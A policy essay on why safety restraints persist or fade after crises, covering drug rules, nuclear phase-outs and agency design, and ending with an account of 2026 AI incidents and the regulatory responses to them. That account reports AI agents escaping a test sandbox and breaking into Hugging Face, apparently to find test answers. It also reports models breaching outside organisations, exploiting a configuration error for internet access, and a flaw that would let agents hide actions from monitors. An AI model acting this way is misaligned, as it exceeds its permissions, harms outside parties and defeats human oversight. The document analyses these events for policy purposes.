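Thalidomide's history fits the hypothesis better than the drug industry's does. People originally took it for sleep and morning sickness, and doctors had other sedatives, so it was easy to give up. Researchers later found that it helped with two conditions that had few good treatments: a painful complication of leprosy, and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Although it was still as dangerous to a foetus as before, the FDA approved it for the leprosy complication in 1998 and for myeloma in 2006, under strict rules on pregnancy tests and contraception.

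### What did it cost to replace nuclear power?

Nuclear closures offer the best estimates of V − S, because economists can measure what replaced the lost electricity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of that is the value placed on early deaths from air pollution.

Three economists trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices and the output of wind and solar farms. They then ran the model with and without the reactors that closed after Fukushima, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*).

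Defenders of the phase-out object that pollution did not rise. Dollars & Sense's *Dear Dr. Dollar* points out that coal and gas output stayed roughly constant while renewables grew, and that the European Union caps power plants' carbon emissions anyway. But if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. The argument about the cap is fair for carbon dioxide, but the cap does not cover the soot and other local pollution behind most of the estimated cost.

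The benefits of the closures are harder to estimate. The economists concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Their conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to the risk of a very rare disaster and to the need to store nuclear waste for thousands of years.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, examines deaths in cold weather in Japan. Imported fossil fuels replaced power from the idle reactors, electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions, and people used less heating. By comparing places and months with different price rises, the paper attributes about 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. It compares this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation.

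The 21 cities held only 28% of Japan's population, and the higher prices clearly killed more people than the accident only if the result is extended to the whole country. Simple scaling gives about 4,600 deaths, but it assumes that people elsewhere reacted the same way. Fuel prices were also high worldwide in those years, so the reactors' closure may not explain the whole price rise.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that energy-saving campaigns also caused deaths. The Japanese government set regional targets for saving electricity, and deaths rose most on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Both effects could be real, since one occurs in winter and the other in summer. But if the campaigns also persuaded people to turn down their heating, the first study may attribute to prices some deaths that the campaigns caused.

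The economists estimate that Germany's closures cost about €36 to €96 per resident each year, yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. He suggests that people notice the risk of a nuclear accident but cannot trace a particular death to a coal plant. If so, the inequality should compare perceived harm with perceived cost. A ban can then outlast its economic justification if the people who bear its costs are unaware of them.

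### Value predicts bans better than conditions

Even for bans, ease of replacement only roughly predicts how long restraint lasts. Reactors supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity and about an eighth of Taiwan's, but the two countries' limits on nuclear power lasted equally long. Belgium got around half its electricity from reactors and kept its phase-out law much longer than either country kept its limits.

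Governments probably avoid banning technologies they cannot replace, so the bans available for study mostly concern technologies that were fairly easy to give up. This makes bans in general look more durable than they would be if governments banned every dangerous industry.

When a government sets conditions on a technology, the technology stays in use, so the harm should be compared with the cost of complying rather than with V − S. That cost can be low in a very valuable industry and ruinous in a marginal one. Medicine and banking are both indispensable, yet Congress extended drug approval requirements while regulators have repeatedly loosened limits on what banks can do. An industry's value helps to explain why governments regulate it instead of closing it, but whether the regulations last depends more on who pays for them and who would miss them if they were repealed.

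## Which features of a law or agency help it outlast the crisis?

The way legislators write a rule affects who gains from it later, and so who will miss it if it goes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed six American reforms, on subjects from farm subsidies to airline fares, after they passed. The ones that lasted had broken up the institutions behind the old policy and led companies and other groups to invest in the new one.

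### Why airline deregulation held and tax reform did not

Before 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. That year Congress passed an act that opened the industry to competition and, as Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), provided for the board's closure. The board closed in 1985. In *How to sustain reforms*, a review of Patashnik's book, Kelman notes that deregulation bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from the old system and brought in new ones, while carriers invested in routes that suited an open market. To restore the old system, a later Congress would have had to rebuild the agency and overcome opposition from companies that owed their business to deregulation.

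The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. But Congress did not change how it passed tax bills, so lobbyists could return to the same committees and ask for new exceptions. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

Airline deregulation is an awkward model for safety law because it removed a restraint. Competition created new airlines with a stake in the change, whereas a rule adopted after a disaster mostly creates costs. But some safety rules also give businesses a reason to support them. A shipowner who has paid for a double-hulled tanker does not want to compete with cheaper single-hulled ones.

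### Feedback can strengthen a law or undermine it

Policy feedback is self-reinforcing when a law gives people money, equipment or habits that lead them to defend it, and self-undermining when the law creates opponents faster than supporters. The same law can have both effects at different times. American workers began paying the Social Security tax in 1937, but the first pensions were not due until 1942. In 1939, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount, Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made the pensions more generous, and pensioners later became some of the best-organised voters in the country.

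The repeal of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1989 shows that beliefs about a law can matter as much as its actual effects. Only the richest pensioners would have paid the top charge of $800, but opponents claimed that everyone would. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most.

A law can also fail to win supporters because it gives each beneficiary too little. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding, and a few years later nobody fought hard to keep the programme.

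Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that analysts should check a proposal for such dangers before it passes, as they already check its cost and fairness. Their checklist covers risk factors and warning signs. Patashnik gave one example in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank: a policy whose benefits are spread thinly while a few groups suffer large, immediate losses. His article with Zelizer suggests several more questions:

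- Will supporters receive enough, and soon enough, to notice?
- Do opponents keep the committees or agencies through which they used to get their way?
- Did the law pass narrowly, or against the united opposition of one party?
- Will anyone repair its flaws once they appear?
- Does the government have the staff and legal authority to carry it out?

Most safety rules match Patashnik's example closely, and the design features below are mostly ways to make up for that weakness.

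### What researchers have counted

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that in its first ten years a programme had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending outright. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would end or change substantially within a decade, and just under a tenth would end outright. The risk then declined slowly, and it was higher when the parties' strength in Congress had changed since the programme began.

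*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that major laws written by divided coalitions, for example when different parties held Congress and the White House, were more likely to be amended later than those written by united ones. This can be consistent with Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that party-line laws are more exposed to repeal, because a united party can write a coherent law that needs few corrections but that the other party may still want to abolish. Amendments can also strengthen a law, so a frequently amended law has not necessarily weakened.

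Agencies close surprisingly often. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251, or 59%, had closed by the end of that period. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used nearly the same data to test whether agencies lasted longer if Congress had shielded them from the president.

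| Feature | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Outside normal White House budget review | Nearly 60%, compared with 20% for other agencies |
| Regulatory function | 48%, compared with 25% |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 35%, compared with 25% |
| Required balance of parties among its leaders | More than twice as high as for other agencies |
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than if created by executive action |

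No agency in the data could be more than 52 years old, so the fifty-year figures are largely projections from the model. Lewis also found that boards and commissions were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head, unless they also had fixed terms and party balance.

A restraint can continue after the agency that enforced it is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. An agency can also survive for decades while doing very little. These studies therefore measure how long organisations last better than they measure how long restraint lasts.

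### Statutes and executive orders

A president can cancel an executive order alone, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, even after he controlled for whether an agency was large enough to have its own budget line.

Some orders last anyway. In 1981 Ronald Reagan told agencies to send the White House an estimate of the costs and benefits of each major rule. Later presidents of both parties revised the system but kept it, because it helps them control the agencies. Restraints on dangerous virus research offer a new president no such advantage, and presidents have changed them repeatedly.

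### Independent funding

An agency with its own income does not have to ask for money each year from people who may want to close it. The table's budget review figures are only indirect evidence that this helps it last, because the agencies in that group could often send their requests to Congress without White House changes but still needed Congress to approve the money. More than half of the agencies Lewis lists in this group were government corporations such as Amtrak, the passenger railway, which have little in common with a safety regulator.

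His method may also have exaggerated the effect. He counted surviving agencies' right to bypass review even if they had gained it long after their creation, but for closed agencies he searched the laws that authorised them and could have missed rights granted elsewhere. Stuart Kasdin provides better evidence for automatic funding. According to the Niskanen Center, he found that entitlements, which do not depend on annual spending decisions, helped programmes survive.

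Legislators can shield an agency from the president more easily than from later legislators. The Office of Technology Assessment was outside White House budget review, but it belonged to Congress, which defunded it. Congress also cut funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, even though the bureau gets its money through the Federal Reserve.

### Investigators separate from regulators

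A regulator that investigates accidents may have to blame itself. A separate investigator, such as the NTSB, avoids that conflict and can bring an old problem back to public attention whenever it causes another accident. Lewis names the NTSB as an agency with both party balance and the right to bypass budget review, so its long life fits his results. However, he did not test whether separating investigation from regulation helps an agency survive.

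Legal independence is not a reliable safeguard for an agency. Congress created the independent Chemical Safety Board in 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998, and it has recently lacked a quorum.

### Insurance and liability

Insurers have a reason to keep thinking about accidents after public attention fades, because they will pay for the next one. Since 1866, when boiler explosions were common, Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected the boilers it insures. The nuclear industry's insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An insurer can also raise a careless company's premium without waiting for a regulator to act.

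Most of the evidence is individual cases like these, from industries where insurers can estimate likely losses. After the attacks of 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism because they could not estimate the risk. In 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of any large loss under a three-year programme, which it has since renewed several times. Insurance is least likely to work as a restraint where disasters are rare and enormous, because insurers may refuse to cover them and then have no reason to inspect anyone.

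### Published data

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people rarely organise to defend a health rule that slightly reduces the spread of disease, even if it does a lot of good overall, because they cannot see what they gain. Regularly published data gives at least some of them something to defend, as the fight over the EPA's pollution inventory showed. But that is only one case, and published data can still be removed, as chemical plants' accident plans were from the EPA's website.

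### International standards

An international standard can discourage a country from relaxing its own rules, because doing so may make its products harder to sell abroad or give other governments a reason to relax theirs. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol because members agreed not to buy CFCs from countries outside it. The effect depends on other countries keeping the standard. When the international retirement age for pilots rose, the United States soon raised its own.

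Many treaties are also easier to leave than to join. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against ballistic missiles, and either could withdraw on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 without asking Congress, and the treaty ended the following June. Withdrawal didn't cut either country off from a market, so the treaty lacked the commercial pressure that supports aviation standards.

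### Fixed numerical thresholds

A number leaves officials less room for interpretation than a word such as "principally", which the Federal Reserve reinterpreted over many years to loosen Glass-Steagall. But if the number is a sum of money, inflation changes the rule's effect. At 3% inflation, prices double in about 24 years, so a maximum fine of $10,000 would lose half its real value in that time.

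Inflation can also make a rule stricter. Since the early 1970s American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Over the next fifty years prices rose about sevenfold while the threshold stayed the same, so the rule came to cover much smaller transactions in real terms without a vote in Congress. Legislators can prevent both kinds of drift by linking a rule's dollar amounts to prices. In 2015 Congress told agencies to adjust their maximum civil fines for inflation every year.

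### Sunset clauses

With a sunset clause, a law's supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it. In Lewis's data, temporary agencies were almost four times as likely to close in a given year as similar permanent ones. This is weak evidence that expiry dates close agencies people still want, because many of the temporary agencies had a single task, such as selling the assets of failed savings banks.

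Patashnik advised Democrats drafting a social-spending bill to use short expiry dates only for benefits that would quickly win strong support. His example was dental care for pensioners, which a hostile Congress would hardly dare to take away. He thought programmes with scattered or poorly organised beneficiaries should last at least ten years. By that reasoning, most safety rules should not expire, but surveillance powers safely can, because the agencies that use them will certainly ask for renewal.

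### Permanent rules can lock in mistakes

A lasting rule can still be a bad one. Romano's case for expiry rests on the worry that legislators write crisis laws before they understand the crisis. Rules that were sensible at first can also become outdated. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill, 2018) argues that some basic American statutes, such as the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, have become extremely hard to amend, and that political polarisation is making this worse. If Congress cannot update a law, judges and agencies have to adapt it through interpretation, which voters are less likely to notice.

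Protecting agencies from politicians also makes the agencies harder to coordinate. As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because he thought transport should not be a "political football". Lewis recounts that, as president, Truman complained that transport policy was fragmented, and that he supported a single department that would answer to him.

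Legislators can avoid some of these problems by making a restraint hard to abandon but its details easy to revise. The Clean Air Act, which Patashnik and Zelizer count among the laws that built lasting support despite scattered benefits, requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years. If the agency is late, as it often has been, the old standard stays in force, whereas a sunset clause would have ended it. The Montreal Protocol similarly lets its members speed up the phase-out of a chemical already listed by a vote that binds them all, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

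A procedure that makes a rule easy to improve can also make it easy to weaken. In 2019, for example, the Federal Reserve used its discretion to relax supervision of mid-sized banks. The Clean Air Act reduces this danger by requiring standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when setting them. Such a requirement can be a mistake if compliance costs far more than legislators expected. But Congress can still change it openly, and in the meantime the agency can correct smaller errors without putting the whole law at risk.

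### Does good design cause survival?

Strong coalitions can obtain well-designed laws and then defend them, so a well-designed law might have lasted just as long with a worse design. Lewis tried to separate the effect of design from that of political support by controlling for an agency's function and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House when it was created. The features in his table still mattered. But he had no direct measure of how strongly an agency's supporters backed it, which he acknowledged would have been a better control, so his estimates probably overstate the effect of design.

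They also show how much politics matters after an agency is created. An agency's risk of closure rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation, and more than tripled when one party had created it and the other later controlled both Congress and the White House. Creation by statute only halved the risk, so an agency created by statute but facing a united government of the other party was in more danger than an agency with neither the statute nor the opposition. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), summarising the American research, likewise describe an "unfriendly majority" as a main cause of closure.

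Freitas-Groff could compare referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, but none of these researchers could similarly compare well-designed and badly designed laws that had equal support. Individual cases suggest that neither design nor support is enough alone. The Office of Technology Assessment was legally protected from the president but had too few supporters in Congress. The next president was sympathetic to the 1986 tax reform, but nothing protected it from lobbyists. Design probably matters most when it brings in supporters from outside the original coalition, as airline deregulation did by creating new airlines.

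## What rules followed the AI break-in at Hugging Face in 2026?

By 2 December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, Congress had passed none of the bills that followed. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The main binding rules on advanced AI in the United States came from the states, and the best known of these were older than the break-in.

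### What happened in July

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents that could run software as well as answer questions. They escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data. They appear to have been looking for the answers to the test.

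Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI had missed an earlier sign, much as the nuclear industry did before Three Mile Island. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. The company called the break-in a "warning shot".

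The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August. It is the best outside evidence, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the review and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the weeks in which the problem developed.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three outside organisations, during badly configured tests dating back to April. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had said in July that it knew of nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, so this figure is not a count of similar break-ins.

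### OpenAI paused twice and resumed both times

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then let each run resume once it judged that run safe. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

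OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon, but that at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

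The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

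The pauses limited use, but OpenAI always intended to resume, so their end does not mean they failed, any more than the end of a stay-at-home order does. Their lasting value depends on the conditions OpenAI added before restarting, mainly stronger isolation for risky work and automatic monitoring of agents' actions. Isolation, like a tanker's double hull, takes a lot of engineering at the start. Monitoring costs money every day, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If OpenAI runs short of computing power or falls behind a rival, it will be more tempted to cut monitoring than isolation.

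Outsiders cannot yet tell how well the new safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a test modelled on the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. Less than three weeks later, a different model prompted the second pause. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

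### Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, five months before the break-in, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The written promise offered little protection because the company could drop it whenever competition made it hard to keep.

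In mid-August Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But at the end of the month it said that it had suspended external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies therefore restricted themselves after their agents caused harm, although only one had called it a slowdown. Both were preparing to go public, which gave them reason to avoid both another embarrassing incident and long delays.

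### The White House Accord relies on the companies

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them hacking other systems unintentionally
- an internal team to check that the controls work
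- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick its own. The nuclear industry's inspection body was also voluntary at first, but a regulator and an insurer backed it.

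The accord suggests that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Unlike the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand documents and take companies to court. An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. But the investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the break-in probably did not prompt it.

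### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the break-in?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

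The bill might not apply to the July break-in that prompted it, because the break-in began in the kind of test the bill excludes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes some sense, because testers provoke dangerous behaviour all the time and a duty to report every case could discourage testing.

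A regulator could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, so the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached them. That reading is plausible, but OpenAI would have good grounds to dispute it.

The definition of a covered system is another difficulty. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and might bring the incident within the bill, but only if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which a new model may not have had time to do. The federal cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It could settle some of these questions but could not remove an exclusion that Congress had written into the law.

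### The other two bills

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on the same day by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would fit the July case better. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover unreleased models, but a break-in that exposed limited data might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk.

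Both of these bills mostly set conditions on use, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would limit use itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also halt work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, so the pause would cover many more models. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

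### The November elections changed the fight over state laws

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, though probably more because of electricity bills and local opposition than because of escaped agents.

The Democrats' new majorities are at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models, so he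 is unlikely to sign the superintelligence ban.

Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January and wants his bill passed before then. In late November it was still in committee.

The parties also disagree about preemption, or using federal law to override state law. Technology companies have wanted it for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead. In February 2026 the White House helped stop a Republican's safety bill in Utah by calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

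As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a state could demand a report within three days but could not allow 30. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public.

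At a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group asked for one national standard, because small firms might leave states where compliance was too difficult. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill had failed, objected to a three-year freeze on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A federal minimum that states could exceed would probably make restraint more durable, because stricter state rules would still apply if a later Congress weakened the federal ones.

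### What had begun before July

| Measure | First public step | Binding? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Summer 2026 | No | Main training resumed |
| OpenAI's isolation and monitoring rules | Summer 2026 | No | Tightened before 1 October |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No | Six companies signed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Only if passed | In committee |
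| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June 2026 | Only if passed | Trahan rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Only if passed | In committee |
| California and New York safety laws | 2025 | Yes | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | November 2025 | Yes | In force since July 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The break-in may have sped up the bill but did not prompt it. Illinois's law on audits was also under way before July.

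Other governments were loosening their rules at the time. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group as saying that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, but the European Commission had proposed it eight months earlier. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

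The federal government had also shown in June that it could restrict a model without a new law. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The order was binding, unlike anything in the September accord. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

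### What the break-in caused

OpenAI's training pauses and new safeguards have the clearest link to the break-in, because the company named the break-in as a cause. OpenAI also cited Astra's cyber abilities, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. The Kill Switch Act was also a response to the break-in, though its sponsors introduced it so quickly that they may have had much of the text ready. The accord has a weaker link, because although its promise to prevent unintended hacking matches what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump was also trying to show that the industry could manage without new laws.

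None of these responses is old enough to call durable. The shortest-lived of the nuclear limits lasted eight years, while OpenAI's safeguards have existed for less than five months, a period when the public and Congress were still paying attention. The accord is newer still, and its companies have not yet shown that an outside auditor can make them delay a profitable model.

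## How would governments respond to a failed AI attack, and for how long?

The AI incidents of 2026 did little visible harm, and most of the measures that followed were voluntary. If an AI system caused a serious disaster before people stopped it, governments would probably pass binding rules within two years, provided they agreed on the cause. Requirements to report incidents, audit systems and protect power grids could last for decades. A ban on developing more powerful AI would probably end much sooner, because the technology is valuable and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

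### The argument over warning shots

Many people who want strict limits on AI expect a warning shot to make them possible. They think AI risk sounds so abstract that politicians will act only once something has gone badly wrong. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He said the July break-in might be a "big moment" for the world, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that rapid progress on international rules may be feasible only in a crisis, but that attempts to build the necessary institutions afterwards will probably fail.

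Sceptics think a useful warning shot is unlikely because it would have to meet so many conditions. The event would have to be sudden and shocking, and happen early enough for new rules to help. People would have to blame AI for it and conclude that companies should slow down. After a large cyberattack, governments might instead decide they need more capable AI to defend their networks.

Even an attack on a power grid can attract little public attention. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 was technically simpler, but Americans noticed it because petrol stations ran out of fuel.

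A failed attack is especially easy to dismiss because officials can say that the safeguards worked. Thousands of close approaches between aircraft near Washington led to little change before two collided in 2025.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system clumsy enough to be caught would be much weaker than the superintelligence they fear. If a terrorist used such a system to make a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that they had to build better models for pandemic defence. Soares and Yudkowsky also cite COVID-19, which by August 2025 had not led to a ban on dangerous virus research. The July 2026 ban on federal funding for such research has weakened that example, although it came six years after the pandemic began.

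Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event persuades only people who are already prepared to understand it. If an AI system killed patients in several hospitals, the first reports might blame power cuts or a faulty software update, and much of the public would lose interest before investigators found the real cause. The history of drug regulation suggests that preparing legislators can be enough. Few Americans in 1937 knew anything about medicinal solvents, but Congress already had a drug regulation bill when one of those solvents poisoned patients.

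Others doubt that a disaster is necessary. They point out that air crashes and floods seldom threaten the politicians who write the rules, whereas an uncontrolled AI system might kill everyone, including heads of government. Leaders who believed this would treat it like the threat of war. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, because both the United States and the Soviet Union said after the Second World War that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. But the two governments could not agree on terms and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, which suggests that leaders may still race to build a technology they fear if they fear their rival more.

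A 2025 essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, warns that overreaction to a large AI disaster could stall useful AI, as accidents stalled nuclear power. It cites an analysis associating Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. American reactor orders had collapsed before that accident, so the figure probably exaggerates its effect. The essay recommends light oversight, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and response plans that government and industry agree on beforehand. Many supporters of strict rules also want incident reports and response plans. They disagree with the essay mainly about whether governments should limit AI development itself.

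### How the Iraq War followed from an unrelated attack

A government may also respond forcefully to the wrong problem. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an online essay from 2025, uses the American invasion of Iraq as its example. From 1997 a think tank, the Project for the New American Century, argued for removing Saddam Hussein, and people who shared its views later joined George W. Bush's administration. They were one faction among several, and Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy. Iraq had no part in the attacks of September 2001, but the attacks made a hostile state with suspected chemical and biological weapons seem far more dangerous. American troops invaded 18 months later and found no stockpiles of these weapons.

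The public did not call for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. Officials also chose from the plans they already had. A reader of the essay noted that 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens, yet nobody had a plan ready to invade Saudi Arabia, and doing so would have caused an oil crisis.

A similar process could help people who want to restrain AI. If a criminal caused a disaster with a fairly simple model, politicians who already feared superintelligence might take the opportunity to ban it. But the same disaster could strengthen the position of officials who want to outpace China. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year Congress had put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

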